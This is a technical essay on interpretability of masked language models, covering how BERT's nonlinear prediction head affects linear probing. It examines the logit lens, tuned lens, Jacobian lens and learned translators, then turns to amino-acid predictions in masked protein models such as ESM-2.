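Removing the normalization bias in BERT-base nearly doubled the divergence, making rare words more probable and common words less so. Removing the per-token bias had much less effect, even though it has a separate number for every word and would be the obvious place to store word frequencies.

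We can see how a single vector does this by writing $h$ for the normalized and scaled vector before the head adds its bias $\beta$:

$$\ell_t = u_t \cdot h + \big(u_t \cdot \beta + c_t\big)$$

The part in brackets is added to each word's score and depends only on the word, not the sentence. In BERT-base, the term $u_t \cdot \beta$ has a rank correlation of 0.84 with word frequency. The biases shift the hyperplane between two words towards the rarer one without changing the hyperplane's orientation.

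So part of a prediction comes from the head rather than the layer being read. The head would favour common words even if the hidden state $h$ were zero, so if it ranks them highly when given a hidden state from layer 6, that isn't evidence that layer 6 contains word frequencies. A fair baseline for any such reading is the head's prediction from an input that carries no information about the sentence.

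Kobayashi and colleagues go further and argue that the frequency information doesn't exist in the hidden states before the head. Their evidence is that these states are almost perpendicular to the bias, with an average absolute cosine of 0.08 in BERT-base. Random 768-dimensional vectors would average about 0.03.

I don't think this is enough for BERT. They measured the vectors just before the head adds the bias, and in BERT these have already been through the dense layer and the GELU, while the last hidden state comes before both. A small cosine also doesn't rule out decodability, since a probe can read a concept from a direction that makes up very little of a vector's length. The finding that the bias supplies most of the push towards common words along its own direction does hold up.

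The study leaves out the dense layer's weights and the normalization's scale, so it doesn't measure how nonlinear the head is. It also doesn't report what deleting the bias does to BERT's accuracy. Deleting the bias raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 19.4 to 65.9 in GPT-2 small, but only from 11.4 to 12.1 in GPT-2 xl.

### Theories that assume a linear unembedding

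Several proposed explanations of why linear probes work so well start from the same formula as the hyperplane argument, so we can ask where in BERT that formula holds.

**Linear identifiability.** Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, ask how much two models can differ internally if they always make the same predictions. Take a model with final vectors $z$ and token vectors $u_t$, and another with $z'$ and $u'_t$. If the probabilities agree, so do the log-odds of any two tokens $a$ and $b$:

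$$(u_a - u_b) \cdot z = (u'_a - u'_b) \cdot z'$$

With $d$ coordinates, we pick $d$ pairs of tokens and put the differences into the columns of two matrices, $L$ and $L'$. This gives $L^\top z = L'^\top z'$. If the token vectors are varied enough for both matrices to be invertible, then

$$z' = (L'^\top)^{-1} L^\top z$$

and the two models' final vectors are the same up to a linear map. To include biases, we append a constant 1 to $z$ and the bias to each token vector.

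This is a strong result for probing because an invertible linear map can't create or destroy linear decodability. A probe can adjust its weights to undo the map, so a concept would be linearly decodable in both models or in neither. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes a related "all-or-none" theorem, which holds under specific conditions for models with the same output distribution. *All or None* (2024) studies linear properties of this kind in next-token predictors.

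Roeder and colleagues count BERT among the models that their theorem covers. In their appendix, they write BERT's score for a token as the dot product of a transformer's output with the token's vector, and don't mention the dense layer. This is correct only if "the transformer" includes everything in the head before the unembedding. The theorem then applies to the output of the head's normalization, not to the last hidden state. Two BERTs could make identical predictions even if only one of them encoded whether a sentence is a question, in a direction that doesn't affect the dense layer's output. A probe would then find the concept in only one model's last hidden state.

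Their experiments are consistent with a special role for the final vector. They compared GPT-2 models of four sizes on about 2,000 sentences, using a version of canonical correlation analysis that first reduces each set of vectors to its main directions. Vectors from the last layer were more linearly related across models than vectors from three earlier layers. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to these models because they don't make identical predictions. The language-model experiments also didn't include BERT.

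**Directions for concepts.** Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, address the problem that each pair of words has its own hyperplane. They define a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen", or "man" and "woman". Suppose the differences between the paired token vectors all point the same way:

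$$u_{\text{queen}} - u_{\text{king}} = \alpha_1 v, \qquad u_{\text{woman}} - u_{\text{man}} = \alpha_2 v$$

with positive $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$. If we know that the next word is one of a pair, the log-odds for the second word are $\alpha\, v \cdot z$, with the pair's own $\alpha$. One direction $v$ then works as a linear probe for every pair. Unlike a probe fitted to labelled text, it doesn't pick up correlated concepts. If French texts were mostly about men, for instance, an ordinary probe for language might learn to use gender.

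Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts on LLaMA-2, a left-to-right model with 7 billion parameters. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts, the differences between paired words lined up much better than those between random pairs. The direction from French to Spanish, which they computed only from token vectors, also separated passages of French and Spanish Wikipedia, while the direction from male to female did not. When they added a male-to-female direction to the final vector for "Long live the", the most probable next word changed from "king" to "queen".

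In BERT, this theory, like the previous one, applies after the head's normalization. The per-token biases change it slightly by adding $c_{\text{queen}} - c_{\text{king}}$ to the log-odds of one pair and $c_{\text{woman}} - c_{\text{man}}$ to those of the other, so the pairs share a direction but have different thresholds.

If we add a direction to the last hidden state instead, the theory gives no guarantee. In the four-point example, adding (1, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 0) changes the preferred verb from "is" to "are". Adding the same vector to (0, 1, 0) gives (1, 1, 0), which changes the verb from "are" to "is".

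Park and colleagues acknowledge that they don't address the activations of intermediate layers. Lee and colleagues stress this limit and extend it to later work by Jiang and others, who argue that the softmax and the cross-entropy loss push a model towards linear structure. Newer theories often start with the same kind of model. For example, *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) also defines a model by a softmax over dot products, and considers only left-to-right models.

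Lee and colleagues also point out that the theory covers the final layer, yet most experiments find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network, and several of the known nonlinear representations were found in the last layer. The reason for this mismatch is an open problem. BERT's part-of-speech probes fit the same pattern, performing best at layers 6 to 8.

Saurez and colleagues make the most ambitious claim, that linear structure necessarily results from the transformer architecture. They argue that the parts of a transformer exchange information through linear maps, such as the unembedding and the path by which an attention head copies values from one position to another. Any feature that passes through such a map, they say, must occupy the same subspace in every context.

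The stated assumptions are a left-to-right model, layers that only add their output to the running vector, and a linear output layer. BERT violates all three because it attends in both directions, normalizes the sum in each layer, and predicts tokens through a nonlinear head.

Much of the theorem's conclusion is already in its definitions. It covers only "communicable" features, and a feature is communicable only if some weighted sum of the linear map's outputs recovers its value. A weighted sum of a linear map's outputs is also a weighted sum of its inputs, so the theorem assumes linear decodability from the start. It doesn't establish which concepts will be communicable in a given model.

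Their experiment with a nonlinear head is more informative for BERT. They trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, where 1 divided by 2 is 49 because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. The model's head was a multilayer perceptron instead of a linear unembedding. They also trained a linear probe on the same hidden states, without letting the probe influence the model.

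In one run, the head reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems and the linear probe about 20%. Guessing would give about 1%, so the probe could recover some information from the hidden states, but it missed most of what the head used. In other runs, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, a known solution to this kind of problem, and the probe succeeded too.

With a linear head, the first outcome would be impossible, because the head would itself be a linear probe with 95% accuracy. With a nonlinear head it is possible, and it evidently happens in some training runs. We can't assume that it also happens in BERT, because arithmetic with 97 numbers is very different from English, and a model trained on billions of words may reach a different kind of solution.

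The argument about attention carries over to BERT better than the one about the unembedding. BERT's attention heads compute their values as linear functions of the previous layer's hidden states, with no normalization in between, so every hidden state below the last is used linearly. The attention weights and the feed-forward sub-layers also use these states, but nonlinearly. At a masked position, only the prediction head uses the last hidden state. The head begins with a linear map, the dense layer, but the prediction depends on how the GELU transforms the result. In the four-point example, the difference $x_1 - x_2$ is linearly decodable, but the verb is not.

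*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. For example, we could apply any invertible linear map to BERT's last hidden state and adjust the dense layer in the prediction head to cancel it, leaving every prediction unchanged. We generally can't cancel a map applied directly before the GELU in this way, because the GELU acts on each coordinate separately and a rotation would mix them.

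### How nonlinear the head is on real inputs

However, a single dense layer may behave almost linearly on the hidden states that BERT actually produces, in which case the separating boundary would still be close to a hyperplane.

The GELU makes this plausible, because half of it is a straight line. It splits exactly into

$$\mathrm{GELU}(z) = \frac{z}{2} + z\left(\Phi(z) - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

The second term has the same value for $z$ and $-z$, and contains all of the nonlinearity. How much it matters depends on the inputs. If a unit's inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, the best straight line accounts for about 99% of the variance in its output. With a standard deviation of 1, this drops to 72%. A unit whose inputs are nearly all above 2 is also close to linear, because the GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged.

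We would need the distribution of these inputs in BERT to know which case applies, and even that wouldn't tell us how often the curvature changes the predicted word. In the four-point example, only the curved part of the GELU affects the choice of verb. A head could be 99% linear by variance and still have some of its predictions determined by the remaining 1%. It could also be strongly curved in ways that rarely change the predicted word.

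The probing results give the reply some indirect support. BERT's head has the same basic form as Li and Subramani's nonlinear probe, which was less than a point better than their linear probe at predicting inflection from BERT-base's last layer. A hidden layer therefore hardly helps to decode inflection, even though BERT's architecture would have allowed a nonlinear encoding. But the probes predicted human labels for visible words, not BERT's choice of a missing word.

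A direct test would use masked positions and the model's own preferences. One version would train a linear probe on the last hidden state to predict whether BERT prefers "is" or "are", then check the probe on new sentences. If the head were linear and had no normalization, some linear probe would always be right, so any errors that persist with plenty of training data would measure how far the boundary is from flat. Another version would replace everything between the last hidden state and the unembedding with the best-fitting linear map and count how often the top word changes. This version tests all the words at once and needs no labels.

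## Learned translators from BERT's intermediate layers to its output

Most of the probes in earlier sections needed human labels such as "noun" or "plural". We can avoid labels by using BERT's prediction head, which turns a hidden state into a ranking of words. For example, we can give it the hidden state from layer 6 instead of the last layer and see which words it ranks highest.

Applying BERT's output head directly to the hidden states of early layers produces nonsense. But if we first multiply the hidden state by a learned matrix, called a translator, the head often predicts the same word as the full model. This is limited evidence that the early layers encode the missing word linearly, because the head applied after the matrix is nonlinear.

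### The logit lens

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposed the version without a matrix in a 2020 post called *interpreting GPT*. GPT-2 gets its word probabilities by normalizing the last hidden state and multiplying it by the unembedding $E$. The *logit lens* does the same to the hidden state $h^{(\ell)}$ of an earlier layer $\ell$:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}\big(h^{(\ell)}\big) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{LN}(h^{(\ell)})\,E\big)$$

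In the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, the token the model finally predicted usually ranked near the top by the middle layers. After the text "GPT-3, an", the early predictions included "enormous" and "massive", which are wrong but plausible.

The post gives two reasons why the logit lens works. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so by default the coordinates keep their meaning from one layer to the next. Training also penalizes large weights, which favours many small changes over one big one. Neither reason guarantees success, because a model could rotate every vector at each layer and still make the same predictions, and the logit lens would then produce nonsense.

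The lens fails on some models that, like GPT-2, predict text from left to right. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, report that it works poorly on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and the smallest OPT model. In BLOOM and OPT, its top word was often the input word in more than half of the layers.

### Why it fails on BERT's early layers

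BERT's normalization makes the problem worse because it is applied to the hidden state itself, twice per layer, so the hidden state changes even if the remaining sub-layers add nothing. In that case, GPT-2's hidden state would reach the head unchanged, since GPT-2 normalizes only a copy of it before each sub-layer.

Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, worked out the effect exactly. They split a BERT hidden state into four parts: what remains of the input vector, the attention outputs, the feed-forward outputs, and constants such as biases. After $\Lambda$ sub-layers, an input vector $x$ has become

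$$\frac{g_1 \odot g_2 \odot \cdots \odot g_\Lambda}{s_1 s_2 \cdots s_\Lambda} \odot x$$

where $g_\lambda$ is the learned scale in normalization $\lambda$ (one number per coordinate), $s_\lambda$ is the spread it divides by, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The spreads affect all coordinates equally, but the learned scales don't. Between layer 4 and layer 24 of BERT-large there are 40 normalizations. If one coordinate had a scale of 1.1 in each of them and another had 0.9, the first would grow about 3,000 times larger relative to the second. Real scales vary from layer to layer and partly cancel, but the logit lens makes no correction for them at all.

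It also leaves out the constants that later layers would have added, although BERT's head was trained only on hidden states that include them. On ordinary text, Mickus and colleagues found that constants made up as much as 23% of BERT-base's final hidden state, and the input vector only 4.5%. They measured each share as the dot product of that part with the whole hidden state, divided by the hidden state's squared length.

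BERT's output head can still recover input words from some intermediate layers if the words aren't masked. In *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*, Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020) applied the head to every layer of several versions of BERT and ALBERT, a BERT variant whose layers share weights, using sentences without masks. In most of these models, the head's top prediction at the intermediate layers matched the input word more than 80% of the time. The exceptions were layer 0 in general and BERT-large, which did much worse in its early layers.

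This result provides little evidence about prediction. The unembedding reuses the input vectors, so the head can match a visible word to its own vector even after some distortion, but a masked position has no such vector to match.

### Fitting a matrix to the last layer

Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions* (published in 2024), corrected the format with linear regression. Their main BERT experiments used BERT-large, with 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per hidden state. They took 9,000 Wikipedia sentences, replaced one random token in each with [MASK], and recorded the hidden state at that position in every layer. For each layer $\ell$, they then found the matrix $A_\ell$ that best predicts the last layer:

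$$\min_{A_\ell} \sum_{n=1}^{9000} \big\| h_n^{(\ell)} A_\ell - h_n^{(24)} \big\|^2$$

The fit uses only the masked position, so the translator can't collect more context from other words. The fit also doesn't use the missing word, the head or BERT's predictions. To get a prediction, Yom Din and colleagues pass $h^{(\ell)}A_\ell$ to BERT's own head. Their baseline is the logit lens, which passes $h^{(\ell)}$ to the head unchanged.

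They tested the translators on 3,000 other sentences, using three measures. The first is $r^2$, which compares the translated state with the true last hidden state. For one coordinate with true values $y_n$, average $\bar y$ and predicted values $\hat y_n$,

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_n (y_n - \hat y_n)^2}{\sum_n (y_n - \bar y)^2}$$

and the reported score is the average over all coordinates. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. If the true values are 1, 2 and 3, the predictions 1.2, 2 and 2.8 score 0.96. The predictions 3, 4 and 5 score −5, even though they are off by the same amount each time.

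*Precision@k* measures whether the top word from the translated state is among the full model's top $k$ words. *Surprisal* is the negative logarithm of the full model's probability for that word. For example, if the full model completes "my dog is [MASK]" with "hairy" at 40% and "hungry" at 30%, and the translated state ranks "hungry" first, Precision@1 is 0, Precision@5 is 1, and the surprisal is 1.20 with natural logarithms. If the translated state's top word instead had a probability of 0.01% under the full model, the surprisal would be 9.21.

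Both measures compare the translator's output with BERT's, not with the word that Yom Din and colleagues removed, so a translator receives full credit for reproducing BERT's mistakes.

### Results on BERT

The translators had a higher $r^2$ than the logit lens throughout the network. For most pairs of layers in BERT, leaving the hidden state unchanged failed completely. Yom Din and colleagues take this as a sign that every layer changes the hidden states substantially. I'm not sure it is, since a constant shift was enough to give an $r^2$ of −5 in the example above. A fairer baseline would give each coordinate its own scale and shift, which takes only 2,048 numbers, compared with about a million for the matrix. Comparing the translators with this baseline would show how much of their improvement comes from undoing BERT's normalizations.

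The difference in predictions was just as large. In the first ten layers, the translators' precision ranged from 8% to 52%, depending on the layer and on whether $k$ was 1, 5 or 10, while the logit lens's precision stayed close to zero for every $k$. The translators' Precision@1 was above 25% from layer 3 onwards. BERT-base showed the same pattern.

To show what the translators recover, the table lists the five highest-ranked words for two of the paper's examples, "aldridge had shoulder surgery in [MASK]." and "you will be asked to [MASK] continue reading", which is the end of a longer sentence.

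| Readout | "surgery in [MASK]" | "asked to [MASK] continue reading" |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, logit lens | fellowship, employment, agreement, ##ostal, ##com | ##com, accreditation, ©, fellowship, summer |
| Layer 4, translator | time, it, her, them, work | be, get, go, help, have |
| Layer 12, translator | 2009, 2008, 2010, 2006, 2007 | be, please, help, simply, say |
| Layer 24, full model | september, november, december, august, july | please, simply, also, again, immediately |

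At layer 4, the logit lens gives "fellowship" and "##com" (the ## marks the continuation of a word) for both sentences, which suggests that the head is responding to the unfamiliar format rather than to the sentence. The translator's words at layer 4 fit the word just before the gap, with nouns and pronouns after "in" and verbs after "to". By layer 12, the translator gives dates for the surgery, though they are years instead of months. For the other sentence, it gives a few words that also fit before "continue". It still scores zero on Precision@1 for both sentences.

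To credit this kind of partial success, Yom Din and colleagues took 50 news sentences and checked by hand whether the top five words at each layer from 0 to 24 were grammatically plausible. They found 85.4% of the words plausible for the translators, against 52.8% for the logit lens. The logit lens does much better here than on precision, partly because the average includes the late layers, and the two methods are identical at layer 24. Grammatical plausibility is also a lenient standard, since it accepts odd phrases such as "surgery in it", where a pronoun is allowed.

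The translators generalized well to other text. When Yom Din and colleagues fitted them to news sentences and tested them on Wikipedia, BERT's Precision@1 fell by only 0.1% on average, and in the opposite direction it rose by 1.1%. For GPT-2, it fell by 5.5% and 8%, respectively. Both corpora are edited English prose, so the test is not very hard, but the results make it unlikely that the matrices had merely memorized the topics of the training sentences.

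The method can also save computation by stopping as soon as the leading word is far enough ahead of the second. While agreeing with the full BERT-large 95% of the time, a system with translators could skip an average of 4.8 of the 24 layers (20%), and the logit lens, which uses no translator, could skip 3.5 (14.6%). So the late layers are close to the final format even without a translator. These figures count only the skipped layers and leave out the computation needed to run the head after each layer to check whether to stop.

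### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues developed a similar method at the same time, and the word "translator" comes from them. Their *tuned lens* adds a learned constant vector $b_\ell$:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h) = \mathrm{LogitLens}\big(hA_\ell + b_\ell\big)$$

For BERT, the extra vector makes less difference than we might expect. Each BERT hidden state is the direct output of a normalization with scales $\gamma_i$ and shifts $\beta_i$. Before those are applied, the coordinates add up to zero, so every hidden state $h$ from a given layer satisfies

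$$\sum_i \frac{h_i}{\gamma_i} = \sum_i \frac{\beta_i}{\gamma_i}$$

The right-hand side is the same for every sentence. Unless it is zero, a matrix can use this weighted sum to produce any constant vector, so Yom Din and colleagues' translators can do everything that the tuned lens's translators can. GPT-2's hidden states don't have this property, so the constant vector makes a difference there.

The more important difference is in the training. The tuned lens minimizes the KL divergence between the full model's distribution $p$ and the lens's distribution:

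$$\min_{A_\ell,\, b_\ell}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p \,\big\|\, \mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h^{(\ell)})\big)\Big]$$

Least squares penalizes errors in every direction of the last hidden state, including directions that don't affect the head's output. The KL loss penalizes only errors that change the predicted probabilities, but training with it takes far more data. It used 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, about 66 million in all, while the regression used 9,000 hidden states. Yom Din and colleagues said it would be valuable to compare the accuracy of the two methods, but they didn't do so.

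On left-to-right models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted text much better than the logit lens. It also removed most of the logit lens's bias towards certain words, which was 4 or 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo. Belrose and colleagues then found the directions in the hidden state that most influenced the tuned lens and removed them from the model's hidden states. These directions tended to have a disproportionate influence on the model's output too, so the lens probably relies on information that the model also uses.

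None of this evidence comes from a masked language model. Belrose and colleagues caution that the tuned lens, like the logit lens, is mainly a tool for models that normalize before each sub-layer, because the layers of those models more clearly refine a single running prediction. BERT normalizes after each sub-layer. The success of Yom Din and colleagues' simpler matrices suggests that a learned translator can still work in BERT, but a tuned lens would also have to train through the GELU in BERT's prediction head, which would make the lens harder to interpret.

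### The Jacobian lens

A newer method calculates the matrix from the model's derivatives instead of fitting it to the last layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, calls it the *Jacobian lens*. For a small change to the hidden state at position $t$, the Jacobian gives the resulting change in the final hidden state at position $t'$. The lens averages this over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

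$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h^{\text{final}}_{t'}}{\partial h^{(\ell)}_{t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

The Jacobian lens then multiplies a hidden state by $J_\ell$ and applies the model's usual normalization and unembedding. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) places it in the same family as the logit lens and the tuned lens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that those two estimate which token the model will predict next, while the Jacobian lens describes how the current hidden state influences the output, including words that come later.

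An informal replication on GPT-2 failed. The Jacobian lens ranked the model's own top word lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. It also did worse on words up to five positions ahead, where it should have had an advantage. The replication used at most 150 text sequences, and its models were far smaller than Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models in the original study. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2 but badly on BERT, so the result is weak evidence about BERT.

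No one seems to have published an application of this method to a masked language model, and the method would need changes first. The condition $t' \ge t$ makes sense only if information flows from left to right. For BERT, we could measure the effect at the masked position alone. A derivative also leaves out the constants that later layers add, and in BERT these are a sizeable part of the final hidden state.

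### A linear translator in a nonlinear readout

The translator $A_\ell$ is linear, but the complete path from layer $\ell$ to BERT's prediction is

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\mathrm{LN}\big(\mathrm{GELU}(h^{(\ell)} A_\ell W + b)\big)\,E + c\Big)$$

where $W$, $b$, $E$ and $c$ belong to the head. The product $A_\ell W$ is just another matrix. The whole readout is therefore a nonlinear probe with one hidden layer of 1,024 GELU units, in which $A_\ell$ is the only part that the experimenters fitted. In GPT-2, by contrast, normalization is the only nonlinear step, so a successful translator there comes much closer to a linear probe.

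The earlier example of four hidden states shows the difference. No plane separates the two states for which the head chooses "is" from the two for which it chooses "are". Suppose an intermediate layer contains the same four states as the last layer. The best translator then leaves them unchanged, and Precision@1 is 100%. But no linear probe on that layer can get more than three of the four right, and if the four are equally common, a probe trained on the usual cross-entropy loss gives each verb a probability of 50%.

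A linear probe can also succeed where the translator fails. Suppose the intermediate hidden state contains a single number, 1 for "is" and −1 for "are", and later layers combine it with information from other positions to produce the four final states. A linear probe on the intermediate layer is always right. But the two final states for "is" average (0.5, 0.5, 0), and so do the two for "are", so the translator, fitted by least squares, predicts that point every time. The head turns it into "is", and Precision@1 is 50%.

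So we can't tell from precision alone whether the missing word is linearly decodable. High precision does show that, for many sentences, we can replace all the remaining layers with one matrix and still get BERT's answer. Since the matrix acts only on the masked position, the information needed for those answers must already be there. This holds for at least a quarter of BERT-large's top predictions by layer 3, minus any the translator could get right without context.

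The finding is a little surprising because, in another experiment, Mickus and colleagues fitted linear maps to BERT-base's individual feed-forward sub-layers, and the maps left 30–60% of the variance in the outputs unexplained. These sub-layers are clearly not linear, at least on ordinary text. But their outputs are only added to a running total, and much of the unexplained variance may not affect which word ranks first.

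### Controls for the translator result

At layer 0, a masked position contains no information about the sentence's words. A translator from this layer can learn only which final states are typical, perhaps with some adjustment for position. Its precision is therefore the baseline for guessing without context, which includes the effect of the head's preference for common words. Yom Din and colleagues fit translators from layer 0 but don't report the score separately in their text. The lowest precision they mention for the first ten layers is 8%, so if precision rises with depth, Precision@1 at layer 0 was probably about 8% or less, well below the 25% at layer 3.

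The extra 17 points or so may come largely from easy words. The experiment masked random tokens, which include many commas, full stops and words like "the", and one or two neighbouring words are often enough to predict these. Scoring function words and content words separately would show how much BERT has computed by layer 3 beyond these easy predictions.

Yom Din and colleagues conclude that these models have more linear structure than the residual connections alone can explain. Their evidence is that translators beat the unchanged hidden state, which is a weak baseline in BERT because of the normalizations. Running the same procedure on a BERT with random weights would show how much of this structure comes from the architecture, but they don't report this control. It would be informative only if the untrained model's output depended on the sentence. If the model gave the same top word for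 nearly every sentence, a translator could reach a Precision@1 close to 100% by always producing that word.

Wallat, Singh and Anand (2021), in *BERTnesia*, froze BERT-base and trained a new masked-word head for every layer, then tested the heads on factual sentences such as "The capital of Alabama is [MASK]". They attribute about 24% of the factual knowledge they found to intermediate layers, and 7% of the types of fact were easiest to recover from an intermediate layer. Evaluating a translator would miss such facts, because it counts any departure from BERT's final answer as an error. Some of the 24% may be luck, because twelve heads have twelve chances to get a fact right. A fair comparison would be with twelve heads trained separately on the last layer.

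These heads don't test whether concepts are linearly decodable, because they are nonlinear. *BERTnesia* (2020), an earlier version of the study, reports that each head has the same architecture as BERT's own, including the GELU activation, and about 24 million parameters.

The obvious way to remove the nonlinearity is to train a linear softmax probe directly from layer $\ell$ to the vocabulary. For BERT-large, this probe has about 31 million weights, and 9,000 sentences would be far too few to train it if each supplied only its top word, since most of the 30,000 tokens would rarely or never come first. Belrose and colleagues made the nearest published attempt, learning a new unembedding for each layer of their left-to-right models. These unembeddings needed considerably more training than translators and often predicted worse. This is probably a failure of training rather than evidence against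 linear decodability, because a new unembedding has more freedom than a translator followed by a fixed one.

**A linearized head.** We could also keep BERT's unembedding and replace only the nonlinear steps before it with a linear approximation. *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT* (2021) proposes measuring what such a replacement loses by training a linear approximation of a component and averaging the cosine similarity between the approximate and real outputs. A score of 1 means the component is effectively linear. The same score would work for BERT's head.

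Yom Din and colleagues report neither a direct linear probe nor a linearized head, but a small change to their regression would provide both. Let $z_n$ be the vector that BERT's head multiplies by the unembedding, after the GELU and the normalization. If we fit the matrix to $z_n$ instead of the last hidden state,

$$\min_{B_\ell} \sum_n \big\| h_n^{(\ell)} B_\ell - z_n \big\|^2$$

then the score for token $t$ is $h^{(\ell)} B_\ell \cdot u_t + c_t$, where $u_t$ is its vector in the unembedding and $c_t$ its bias. This is a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates plus a constant, so the readout is a true linear probe. It has as many fitted numbers as the original translator and can use the same 9,000 sentences. At layer 24, its precision would show how often a linear head gives BERT's answer. At layer 3, a Precision@1 near 25% would mean that the GELU contributes little and that BERT's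 eventual choice is linearly decodable about as often as the translator suggests. A much lower score would be harder to interpret, because least squares may simply be a poor way to fit the probe. The next step would then be to train $B_\ell$ on the KL loss, with far more sentences.

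## Amino-acid predictions inside masked protein models

A protein is a chain of amino acids. Each of the twenty standard amino acids has its own letter, so biologists can write a protein as a string such as "MKTAYIAK". A masked protein model treats each letter as a token. It takes a protein of $L$ letters and outputs an $L \times 20$ table, with a score for every amino acid at every position (*How to make the most of your masked language model*, 2026). Masked training suits proteins because the chain folds, so the amino acids that constrain a position may lie on either side of it in the string. Biologists can also use the model to score a mutation by masking the position and comparing the probabilities of the new and original amino acids. The best-known family is Meta's ESM-2, whose models range from 8 million to 15 billion parameters.

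Unlike the BERT studies, studies of masked protein models have used the tuned lens and a linear probe that predicts the missing token directly from each layer.

### Chance agreement with twenty amino acids

The BERT translators were judged by how often their top token matched the full model's. A random guess would match 5% of the time among 20 amino acids, compared with 0.003% among BERT's 30,000 tokens. Precision@10 would be a poor measure for proteins, since ten random picks from 20 amino acids would include the full model's top choice 50% of the time.

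The realistic baseline is higher than 5%, because models don't choose all amino acids equally often. Let $q_a$ be the share of masked positions where the full model ranks amino acid $a$ first. A readout that ignores the protein and always gives the same answer can reach an agreement of

$$A_0 = \max_a q_a$$

Suppose, to invent a figure, that the full model ranks leucine first at 30% of masked positions. Leucine makes up only about a tenth of natural proteins, but it's a sensible guess whenever the context says little. A readout that always outputs leucine then scores 30%. If another readout reaches an agreement $A$ of 50%, it has achieved

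$$\frac{A - A_0}{1 - A_0} = \frac{0.5 - 0.3}{1 - 0.3} \approx 0.29$$

of the possible improvement. For BERT-large, the equivalent baseline was probably about 8% or less, so the correction matters much less there.

The baseline is easy to measure in ESM-2. In Meta's code, the vector at a masked position starts as all zeros, and the model adds no position vector to it. Before the first layer, every masked position in every protein therefore has the same vector, so a translator must give the same probabilities for all of them. It minimizes the tuned lens's KL loss by outputting the full model's average distribution.

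### Seven families of protein models

*From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) examines whether protein models suffer from the "curse of depth", the finding that many late layers in left-to-right language models contribute little. It compares 26 models from seven families: three use masked training (ESM-2, ESM3 and Profluent-E1), two use diffusion, which repeatedly fills in a corrupted sequence (DPLM and DPLM2), and two predict from left to right (ProGen2 and ProGen3).

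They read each layer's prediction directly with the logit lens, and with a tuned lens. They trained the tuned lens's translators on 435,458 sequences from UniRef50, a large protein database, for 250 to 750 steps depending on the size of the hidden states. For the masked and diffusion models, they trained only on masked tokens, which is sensible because a translator could do well on visible tokens by copying the input.

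The test used 40 other proteins, with 15% of tokens masked in the masked and diffusion models. In all seven families, the KL divergence from the final prediction generally fell with depth. Agreement on the top amino acid was often already fairly high in the early layers and stayed stable through much of the network. Siji and colleagues infer that the top prediction is often fixed well before the last layer, and that later layers mainly adjust the model's confidence.

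The evidence from the early layers is weak. Siji and colleagues plot the agreement without a chance baseline, and a readout that used no information about the protein would also produce high, flat agreement. The KL divergence also often barely changed in the early layers, as we would expect if the translators there output something close to the average distribution. In the larger ESM-2 models, agreement rose most in the final layers, so many top predictions must have changed there.

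Siji and colleagues also used each layer to score mutations and compared the scores with laboratory measurements from ProteinGym, a collection of 217 experiments. They computed the scores with each model's own head, without translators.

| Family | Mutation scores by depth |
|---|---|
| ESM-2 | Little improvement in the first half; models with 650 million parameters or more do well by the middle layers, then gain less |
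| ESM3 | Flat for about 60% of the layers, with most gains after that |
| Profluent-E1 | Most gains before the last 40% of the layers |
| DPLM and DPLM2 | Gains level off slightly at 150 million parameters, more clearly in larger models |
| ProGen2 | Little change after the first half in the larger models |
| ProGen3 | Steadier improvement, with a weaker plateau |

ESM-2's poor results in the early layers fit the suspicion that the agreement there is mostly chance. But the hidden states in those layers may also have been in the wrong format for the head, as they were in BERT.

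A third test skipped one layer at some positions and measured the largest effect on masked positions elsewhere in the protein. Skipping late layers usually had little effect, especially in the 15-billion-parameter ESM-2. The test's design partly explains this, because a change at one position can reach another only through attention in a later layer. Skipping the last layer therefore can't affect other positions, however much that layer improves the prediction at the position where it is applied.

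Siji and colleagues conclude that larger protein models use their depth inefficiently, with a subset of layers doing most of the useful computation and the rest making small refinements. An earlier version of *From Words to Amino Acids* covered six models, and its abstract described a uniform pattern that became stronger in deeper models. The current version has two exceptions. ESM3's weakest layers are mostly early ones, and the pattern in ProGen3 doesn't strengthen with size.

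### Which parts of the head the readout includes

Like GPT-2, ESM-2 normalizes before each sub-layer and again after the last layer, so the tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues should suit it better than it suits BERT. But its prediction head has the same steps as BERT's, including the dense layer and the GELU.

Siji and colleagues describe their direct readout as the final normalization followed by the output projection. In ESM-2, this could mean two different things, and the paper has no link to code that would show which one they used.

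If "output projection" refers to the whole head, including the dense layer, the readout is a nonlinear probe, with 1,280 GELU units in the 650-million-parameter ESM-2. As with BERT's translators, high agreement then wouldn't show that the predicted amino acid is linearly decodable.

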